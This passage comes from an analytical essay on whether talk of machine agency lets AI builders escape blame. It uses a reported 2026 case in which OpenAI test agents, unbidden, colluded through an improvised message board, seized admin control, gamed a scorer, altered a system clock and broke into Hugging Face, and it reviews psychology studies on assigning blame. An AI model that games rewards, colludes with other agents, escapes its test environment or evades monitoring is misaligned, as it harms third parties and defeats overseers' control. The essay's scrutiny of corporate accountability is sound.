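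Responsibility therefore depends on who could have foreseen and prevented the harm, and whose job it was to do so. Builders will usually bear the most responsibility by that test. But this conclusion relies on a moral judgement as well as on the fact that people make AI.

### Sentences that leave out the company

Critics object that verbs such as "escaped" and "schemed" make the machine the actor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as an AI civilisation engaged in a conspiracy. Olson replied in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) that this distracts from human failures at OpenAI, and that words like "wanting" introduce unstated assumptions about sentience. She also objected to calling commercial AI companies "labs", as if they were neutral. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher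 at a Bavarian media lab, thought OpenAI and Hugging Face first presented the incident in a way that seemed to blame the model.

OpenAI's later account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), illustrates the problem. It describes the models as having "circumvented controls" while "operating under reduced safeguards". The models are the subject of both phrases, and neither identifies who reduced the safeguards. A fuller description would be that OpenAI reduced the safeguards and its models then got around the remaining controls. Leaving out the models' actions would also mislead, because readers would learn that OpenAI had run a careless test but not that its models had done things outside their assigned tasks. The wording about the models is accurate enough, but it lacks a human subject for the decisions that humans made.

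An article at AIhub distinguishes functional independence from moral agency and describes confusing the two as a way of deflecting responsibility. A system has functional independence if it can choose its own steps, which is all that machine agency means in the extinction argument. Moral agency would mean that it could deserve blame. A writer for UnHerd (2026) also keeps the two apart, observing that AI is starting to show a capacity for agency but not for consciousness, and that the humans who set it in motion will be responsible for its harms.

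### Taking the credit and disowning the harm

A columnist in Salon argued on 12 September that AI's promoters are quick to take credit when a model does something impressive, but describe the products their companies sell as a force of nature when the subject turns to hacking. The columnist insists that executives cannot claim the successes and disown the harms, because both come from decisions that people made.

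The two most celebrated results of that month illustrate the argument. OpenAI claimed that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Anthropic claimed that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. According to the Los Angeles Times, other researchers have disputed both claims and say that their own work came first. Still, neither company suggested that its model's independence reduced the company's share of the credit. If independence does not reduce credit for a proof, it is hard to see why it should reduce blame for a break-in. This is the strongest part of the blame objection, and it does not depend on whether machines think.

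The Salon columnist nevertheless adds such a view, asserting that language models do not think or make decisions. The column's argument does not need this claim, as its best image shows. Somebody releases the brake on a cable car at the top of a steep hill in San Francisco, and nobody knows where the tracks lead or whether anything is in the way. If the car injured people, the police would look for whoever released it. They would do the same if the person had released an animal, which does make decisions of a sort.

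The image of the released brake also supports the extinction argument more than the columnist may have intended. Releasing the brake is wrong because nobody knows where the car will go, and proponents say much the same about training a superintelligence. The columnist dismisses their fears as "campfire stories", but if the builders' warnings were true, building would be a terrible decision by the column's own reasoning.

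### The accountability sink

The institutional claim borrows the term "accountability sink" from Dan Davies, who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine*. It means an arrangement in which a decision has consequences but no person can be made to answer for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hospitality executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later finds that their room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to complain to the executive, who may never learn of the decision's effect.

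An essayist in The Contrarian wrote on 28 September that superintelligent AI is "the ultimate accountability sink", because the more people discuss what the technology might decide for itself, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it now. The essayist describes two ways a future machine could be used as an excuse today. One is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who did not help create it, so people supposedly have to start obeying it now. The essay names no builder who has used this defence. The other, more plausible way is to hint that the future machine has already arrived. The essayist thinks OpenAI did this when it called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and that people stopped asking the company why it had turned the safety lock off.

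Whether superintelligence fits Davies's definition of an accountability sink depends on whether talk about it breaks the link between the people harmed and the people who decided. Much simpler technology can break that link. In 2020 Stanford's medical centre gave early Covid vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, though some administrators and remote workers were on the list. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts that the leadership apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". They attributed no goals or wishes to the software, because its complexity was enough of an excuse. Companies could therefore still build accountability sinks if everyone stopped talking about machine agency.

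The essayist seems to recognise this, because the list of sinks in The Contrarian goes well beyond superintelligence to include the social media "algorithm", competition with China and the duty to maximise shareholder value. All of these let people say that a system left them no choice. The list makes the essay's wider point more convincing, but it weakens the specific charge against the extinction argument, which becomes one excuse among many that companies were already using.

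### What proponents can say in reply

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have answered the blame objection directly, but their argument and statements by others who share their fears suggest several replies.

Most obviously, the book's thesis begins with "if anyone builds it". The disaster in it has a human cause, and the authors want people to stop. Builders hear this as an accusation, as Barnett and colleagues made plain at the start of their essay. A columnist for TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, quoted Coxon's resignation post at length and then concluded that if AI kills everyone, readers should blame the people promoting, developing and imposing it, not the AI. Coxon had already blamed the companies, so the two agree about who would be responsible.

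People who take the extinction argument seriously have also criticized OpenAI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander grants that the company may deserve credit for reporting the attack, but says it may have confessed because the police were already investigating. He asks how many similar incidents, if so, nobody has heard about.

Proponents can also say that critics have misread what they mean by agency. When proponents say that a system "wants" to avoid shutdown, they are predicting its behaviour, not holding it responsible for that behaviour.

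#### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

Attributing a harm to a machine's choices does not generally make its builder less responsible. Much of the disagreement comes from an assumption critics seldom state, that each harm carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so any assigned to the machine must be taken from the builder. Suppose a man keeps a tiger behind a low fence, and the tiger jumps over it and kills a neighbour. The tiger "chose" when to jump and whom to attack, but the owner is no less responsible, because the tiger's ability to do such things was the reason it needed a higher fence. The owner of a more cunning tiger would have had to take even more care.

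Money is different because if the neighbour's family wins $100,000 in damages, the shares that different people pay have to add up to $100,000. But one party's share can pass to another. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an employer who is liable for an employee's wrongdoing takes on the employee's entire share. A builder could take on a machine's share in the same way, and would then gain nothing if the machine were blamed.

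Builders are more responsible for a harm if they foresaw it. A tiger's owner who keeps a low fence because he believes the animal is tame is foolish, but he does something much worse if he keeps that fence after telling his friends there is a 10% chance the tiger will kill the whole street. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by TechCentral.ie that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". Builders who say this in public cannot later claim they were unaware of the risk.

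The reply applies best to builders who accept the extinction argument. An executive who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible may be careless for not having looked into it, but he is not knowingly risking other people's lives. To call him reckless, a critic would have to show that the danger was plain enough for him to have seen it, which depends on the evidence for the argument's six steps.

### Two excuses that survive

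Critics reply that people blame the tiger's owner because they know that a high fence works, whereas step 5 of the extinction argument implies that no fence would hold a superintelligence. After a disaster, its builder could therefore plead that no one could have controlled it.

The claim that a superintelligence cannot be controlled is a poor excuse for its builder. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he drank and then drove. Likewise, if no precaution can control a superintelligence, the builder is responsible for deciding to build one, and a builder who offers this excuse is admitting fault.

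The excuse is more dangerous when builders apply it to present systems, because ordinary precautions would probably have worked on those. Newport sees the Hugging Face attack as negligence. He compares it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. If the public sees such failures as early signs of an uncontrollable mind, it may forgive mistakes that a competent company would not have made. An essay in The Contrarian raises the same worry, and says OpenAI presented as the discovery of a "mysterious creature" something closer to the misuse of a weapon. Proponents can avoid helping the companies make this excuse by saying which failures were preventable, as well as what those failures suggest about stronger systems.

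Newport also thinks that belief in superintelligence makes builders careless. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on their winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. That may well be true of some builders, but it would make them more culpable, so it is a different charge from the claim that the argument excuses them. It also concerns the belief that one's own side must win, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

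The other excuse is the race. Lincoln Square reported that Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell", but said that a pause was impossible because China was not pausing. He added that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots". Every company and country in a race can say that the machine would be built anyway, so they share the responsibility without any of them feeling that their own decision matters.

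A company that stays in the race can be responsible for a great deal even if its departure would leave most of the danger in place. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 10% with every company racing and would fall to 9.8% if one dropped out. With 8.3 billion people alive, that difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to about 16.6 million expected deaths.

The company might answer that leaving would increase the risk, because only its more reckless rivals would remain. Under the weaker version of the extinction argument, that could be true. A careful builder might achieve better odds than a careless one, which would give someone like Hubinger a reason to stay at Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certain version, which critics find the most extravagant, leaves builders much less room for this defence. Their "anyone" includes careful builders, whose superintelligence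 would, in their view, kill people just as surely as a careless builder's.

### Whether people blame the machine instead of its makers

The charge that the extinction argument excuses AI's builders is partly a psychological claim that can be tested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, lists distorted judgements of responsibility among the main concerns about anthropomorphism. It also notes that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies of how human-like descriptions may affect people's sense of their own agency.

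After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined how people divide credit and responsibility for such work. People who differed in how human-like they considered AI also differed in how they allocated responsibility to the AI and credit to the humans involved. Describing the AI as an agent or as a tool could change how human-like it seemed. This supports the critics' view that wording can matter, at least for art.

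Joo studied how people assign blame. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among four parties. On average they gave 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each one-point increase in that rating was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company.

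That looks like the shift the critics fear, but it is partly a product of the method. The shares had to total 100%, so any increase for the AI meant a decrease for somebody else. Still, the company lost more than the programmer or the government did. In the second study, Joo removed the limit and asked how much each party was at fault. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and loved *Star Wars*, while others read about a nameless program. Joo concludes that perceiving a mind in an AI makes people blame it more. Joo is more guarded about whether people then blame the company less, describing this in the summary as a question the studies explored.

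The effect may also depend on the kind of machine. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, a study of people who failed at a game, found links between perceived mind and responsibility when the other player was a robot, but no significant links when it was a computer. Most AI systems that worry proponents have no body, so results from robots may not apply to them.

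#### Separate scales for separate parties

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to the real dispute because it varied how much the AI decided for itself. In its stories, an AI makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

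| What the AI decided | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The method: the user only asked for money | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Participants shifted blame from the user to the AI when the AI had chosen the crime. That seems reasonable, since the user in that version asked only for money. The versions that add a developer are more relevant to the blame objection. In one, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In another, the developer skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both, and did not blame the developer significantly less when the AI had chosen the method itself. Adding the developer reduced the blame they put on the user but hardly changed their view of the AI. The developer's misconduct changed along with the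 AI's independence, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that independence. Even so, participants could regard a machine as highly autonomous and still hold its builder responsible.

Another experiment gives the critics some support. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the method, average blame on the user dropped from 50 to 28, though the user had done nothing different. So people sometimes divide blame even when nobody asks them to. A company that described its product as many separate agents might benefit from this, though the experiment did not test whether blame on a developer would also fall.

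#### Where the machine's share goes

Courts cannot make an AI pay, so it matters whether people who blame an AI still hold the people behind it responsible. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving AI, such as a system that deletes a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them did what the critics fear, assigning 65% to the AI and seeing no reason to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another also blamed the AI but still considered the company's role, noting that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

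The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three of them had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another increased the other three shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%.

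In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with some of the AI's share. Much of this was rescaling, in which a juror increased every share in proportion. After allowing for that, the figure was 27%, or about 7% of all the cases jurors judged. The study had no group that answered twice with the AI still available to blame, so some of the movement may be ordinary changes of mind. Still, it is probably the best evidence that blame placed on a machine can end up on somebody other than its owner.

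It is weaker evidence that anthropomorphism is the cause. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relation between how much people faulted the AI and how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they use every day, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11. Joo asked about the particular AI in each story, which may explain the different result. People may also blame a machine for the same reason they curse a faulty car, without believing it meant any harm.

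#### What happens after people read about catastrophe

None of these studies can show whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and only one can show what hearing that claim does to people. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 Americans, run between January and May 2026. Most participants read articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions with or without human-like wording. In the human-like version, it was remarkable that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to where they ranked the developer.

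Another 97 people read excerpts from articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compared its potential to the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. They also described a chatbot in somewhat more human terms, though the evidence for this was weak. But their ranking of the developer's responsibility hardly changed. The data were about three times as likely if the warnings had no effect on that ranking as if they had one, which is moderate evidence that the warnings did not lead readers to excuse the developer.

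This is the most direct test so far, and its result goes against the blame objection, but the test is limited. A ranking can miss a small shift in blame, because someone who blames the developer a little less may still rank the developer first. A single reading session cannot reproduce the effect of months of headlines about rogue agents. Some of the harms were trivial, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and nobody would expect a warning about extinction to change whom people blame for that.

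A better test would give some people the extinction argument itself and others an unrelated text, then describe an incident in which an AI agent did serious damage that nobody had ordered. Participants would rate the company's blame on a separate scale, so that blaming the AI more would not force them to blame the company less. The critics' claim would be supported if those who had read the argument blamed the company less. But they might blame it more, because it had gone ahead with something it knew to be dangerous, in which case the argument would have the opposite effect to the one the critics claim.

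## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face: two accounts of who was responsible

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million developers use to share AI models and data. The attack is the best real case for testing the blame objection. Nobody told the agents to do it, which makes it easy to blame the machine, but OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop them. Some writers have focused on the agents and others on OpenAI's management. If the blame objection is right, the accounts that focus on the agents should have led people to ask less of the company.

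Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

### What staff saw and what they decided

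The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sealed environment and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a more restricted form, played a smaller part.

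The trouble began in training, before the test. In May, agents that lacked files they needed started leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI's staff saw parts of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut the runs down |
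| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Took the store offline, rebuilt and patched it, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the agents breaking into Hugging Face | Carried on testing |
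| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the ExploitGym runs, told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 23–29 July | One more copy of the research model, still running | Shut down most copies by 23 July, stopped training on 25 July and shut down the last copy on 29 July |

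The restart on 7 July is the hardest of these decisions to defend. Testers have a reason to switch off safeguards that would hide a model's abilities, but doing so makes it more important to secure the test environment. OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken control of one of its systems. It had closed the routes that responders had found, but within a day of the restart agents had reached the internet by another route.

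The decision to let the training runs continue in May probably did lasting damage too. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model it had trained while the first board was running. Working together through improvised channels had helped agents score well in training, so the training had reinforced it. The July repairs wiped the board but could not undo that training.

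Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report by saying that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Missing a warning is different from failing to act on one. Nobody noticed the break-in itself, but on 27 June people saw a warning, investigated it and advised carrying on.

OpenAI eventually learned of its role from Hugging Face. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

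#### Where the timelines disagree

Some published dates conflict, and a few of the differences affect how bad OpenAI's decisions look. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 64-day sequence of failures. That is the correct count from 26 May to 29 July, but OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, after 54 days, and it was this test that led to the attack.

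They also place the best-known figures, about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, under 27 June. Greenblatt (2026) dates the activity of the 1,200 agents to 7–13 July, after the restart. The on-call staff who advised in June against stopping the run were therefore looking at an earlier board, so their advice was less reckless than the article makes it seem.

When the attack started depends on what counts as an attack. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues date its start to 10 July, when an agent found a batch of Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI's report is inconsistent about the first signs. Its narrative starts on 8 May, but its table of events lists agents writing a file to the software store on 20 April.

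### Patel's three civilizations

In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) tells the story mainly through the agents. He describes three secret AI civilizations that rose and fell within three months. The first ended when its messages crashed the software store on 4 July. The second appeared after the restart and attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's systems. He compares an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 to Philip of Macedon, and the agent that took over its work to Alexander the Great. He calls agents with impossible tasks "super desperate" and says they were "giddy with excitement" when they found one another.

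Olson replied that this kind of language distracts from human failures. But Patel's essay offers some evidence for describing the agents in social terms. Patel quotes an agent describing the group as a collective, and points out that the word is the agents' and not his. The agents also behaved like a group. According to Greenblatt, they found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the results. The attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined, grew out of that work. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes METR's view that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

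Patel adds that the agents had no need to do any of this. They assumed, as the test's instructions implied, that the scorer would check for cheating, and hundreds of them attacked another company while trying to get past that check. But OpenAI's scorer apparently checked only whether the answer was right. A list of management decisions can explain why such an attack was possible, but it can't explain why the agents attempted it.

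His emotional words, such as "desperate", explain much less. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had longer to reason. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. "Desperate" summarizes that pattern vividly but leaves out two factors that OpenAI controlled, the choice of tasks and the time allowed.

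Patel does criticise OpenAI. He calls AI training "kinda sloppy", says the company sometimes gives its models impossible tasks by accident, and suggests it was lazy about the scorer. But he also writes that when OpenAI repaired the software store in early July, it did not realise the agents had turned it into a communication network. According to OpenAI, responders had identified an improvised message board on 27 June, eight days before the repairs began, and another team had seen one in May. OpenAI claims only that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and its significance.

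Patel's version presents a failure to act on a warning as ignorance, which is easier to excuse. Critics of such language predict this sort of distortion. One mistake in a long essay isn't enough to show that the language caused it, but readers who relied on Patel would think better of OpenAI than its own report justifies.

### Management as the actor

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Branch (2026) gave the opposite account in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Branch argues that OpenAI chose to develop a system with these abilities, chose the conditions and objectives of the test, and chose not to enable the safeguards, and calls the result a "foreseeable governance failure". Mitchell later made a similar point about the test itself, saying that people had failed to engineer safe testing conditions.

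Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, writing in November, could also cite the decisions OpenAI made after its own monitoring had warned it. They object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned", and argue that the agents' outputs simply result from human processes and decisions. Like a report from Princeton, they propose the term "AI model hazards", which covers conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. A company can be held responsible for these failures as it would be for those of any other product.

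Their main warning is that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". Nobody can fully explain why a model behaved as it did, so an investigation that begins there lets the company present the attack as novel and complex. It is hard to call someone careless for failing to prevent what nobody could have anticipated. Asking who saw the alert on 27 June and who approved the restart ten days later leads instead to records and witnesses.

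OpenAI's public statements give this warning some support. In its first announcement, quoted by Common Dreams, the company described "a new kind of security incident" that it expected to become more common. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) asked whether the models had met the "critical" standard in OpenAI's risk policy. One expert thought that, on a plain reading, they had. OpenAI's spokesperson did not answer the question, but called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report.

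That report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also describes reward hacking, which is what the agents were doing, as a long-standing problem that OpenAI has studied extensively. The scale of the attack was new, but OpenAI had known about the message board for weeks.

Other evidence about what OpenAI could have foreseen is less direct. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that someone had warned the company its training approach could lead to an incident like this one. This warning would matter a great deal if documents confirmed it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, but little can be concluded about the attack from the firings without knowing the reasons for them.

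#### The sentence about the restart

"Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7" obscures a human decision more than any other sentence in OpenAI's report, though it has nothing to do with machine agency. Somebody must have decided to restart the workloads, but the sentence leaves out who. OpenAI also wrote that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response, which leaves open whether anyone had told them.

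This resembles an ordinary corporate case of Davies's accountability sink. One team saw agents using a message board in May, and the on-call staff saw it again in June. If the leaders were never told, each group can say that it lacked either all the facts or the authority to act. A company could end up in the same position after a chemical leak, even if it had no intelligent machine to blame.

### Whether studying the agents helps the company

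Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are right that an investigation should include management's decisions, but they underrate what the agents' behaviour can reveal about those decisions. Some of the most damaging evidence against OpenAI came from studying the agents.

When OpenAI reviewed old training records, it found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model, and that its scoring had rewarded some of it. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed its clock. The training procedure scored this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. An investigator who looked only at alerts and approvals would learn about the on-call staff, but might never ask who was checking what the training rewarded.

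The word "misaligned" also criticizes the builder more than those who object to the word suggest, because it describes a system whose builders failed to give it the aims they intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Specialists would read that as an admission about OpenAI's training, but readers who don't know the term may take it as a remark about the machine's character, so the company should explain whose failure it was.

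#### Whether OpenAI could have controlled the agents

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled these agents. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this. When the company gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions have, their tendency to compromise systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined. The company calls some of these results preliminary.

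A hundredfold reduction would still leave some risk. If it applied equally to all the agents that joined the attack, seven would have joined instead of 700, and one might be enough to find a way in. But seven agents whose most dangerous actions trigger an alarm are a much smaller problem than 700 unmonitored ones.

The events of early July count against the claim. OpenAI's responders had found the compromise and were trying to fix it, but agents got out again within a day of the restart. OpenAI could stop these agents by switching them off, but repairing the holes it knew about was not enough to contain them. This is a reason to treat the problem as more than a conventional safeguard failure.

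### What the outside investigators did not examine

METR's three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 in OpenAI computing credits. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is the best independent evidence about the agents, but it contains little about management.

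OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt give the period it covered as 7–13 July, while Redwood Research's web version of the report gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warning of 26 May and the response after 19 July. The shorter one also leaves out the advice of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July.

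METR acknowledged that it had not covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. It also did not examine what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access and got deep into OpenAI's own cloud systems. Patel finds that episode even more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face.

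Outsiders have published 91 pages that concentrate on the agents' behaviour, but no comparable study of the safety decisions made by OpenAI's staff. The public must rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff saw and decided. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that employees made safety decisions at every step, including how to supervise an untested model and what to do when they found models coordinating.

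This imbalance is better evidence than any choice of words for the concern about investigations that start from the model. But it probably has more to do with access than with a belief in machine agency. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the incident by then had done so with OpenAI's consent. They note that after a plane crash, government investigators can compel evidence. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the new details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying.

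### What the attack suggests about stronger systems

People who fear superintelligence mostly read the attack as evidence against AI's builders. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Jackson and Ford conclude that everyone responsible for the most advanced AI is unprepared, including the companies. If OpenAI restarted a test two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its systems, people who fear superintelligence can reasonably ask what it would do with agents that hid their actions better.

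The incident also gives some support to step 4 of the extinction argument. The agents' task was to solve puzzles, but they acquired administrator powers, other people's credentials and help from one another. Each of these was useful for getting a better score, so the agents didn't need a wish for power to seek them. The support is limited because a drive for test scores is narrower than the long-range goals the argument depends on, and because OpenAI had trained these agents to be unusually persistent.

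The attack also bears on step 6. Kraus doubted the story of Sable partly because he found it implausible that its makers would do no real safety testing. OpenAI was running tests and its monitoring raised alerts, but the monitoring failed because the people who saw the alerts did not do enough. Obstacles like the ones Kraus lists can exist and still fail to stop a system if the people in charge are in a hurry or do not understand what they are seeing.

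Critics can point to the agents' weaknesses. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI eventually shut the models down. People who reject step 6 expect this pattern, in which weaker systems try too early and fail where others can see them. Whether such failures prevent a later disaster depends on how builders respond. OpenAI's first responses were poor, but its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was more encouraging.

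The proponents' reading does not excuse OpenAI. It relies on the main claims of both accounts, that the agents were capable enough to do things nobody had ordered and that the company was careless with them.

### What officials asked

Officials were not slow to pursue OpenAI, which counts against the claim that talk of rogue agents protects companies. On 10 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Senator Josh Hawley had given the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, a criticism of management's decisions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026) shows that Democrats were also concerned.

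Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues report that by early November the Federal Trade Commission, the attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana, and a group of states acting jointly were also looking into the incident. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports an investigative subpoena from Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues complain that public discussion of these inquiries often turns into talk of rogue agents, though the inquiries themselves concern the company.

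California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state wants a court to make OpenAI secure its test environments and monitor its agents, and to impose civil penalties. Engadget also describes the agents as having gone rogue, although the state blames OpenAI.

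California's complaint alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026). *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report by SGGP based on NBC News, says that according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but made only 27 public. California still has to prove these allegations. If the figures are right, OpenAI kept about two-thirds of the incidents from the public, and it would be much harder to call the attack on Hugging Face a rare accident.

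Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report based on MediaPost, says that Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued OpenAI. The groups want the companies to suspend further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control the systems they are creating.

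In this case, describing the agents as independent did not stop people from pursuing the company, but it may still help OpenAI in court. In an August post that Engadget quotes, OpenAI wrote that without proper safeguards, AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the attack on Hugging Face, and a lawyer could use it to argue that the company did not foresee what its agents would do. The obvious reply is to cite the warnings of May, June and early July. Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit could also bring out facts that METR did not examine, such as who approved the restart on 7 July and what they knew about the message board.

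## What each side would make the builders answer for

OpenAI's point that its agents can do things "no human directed" would help the company under some legal rules and make no difference under others. The rules people want to apply to builders also test the blame objection. If fear of superintelligence leads people to excuse AI's builders, we would expect those who fear it most to ask the least of the builders.

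### One accident under three legal rules

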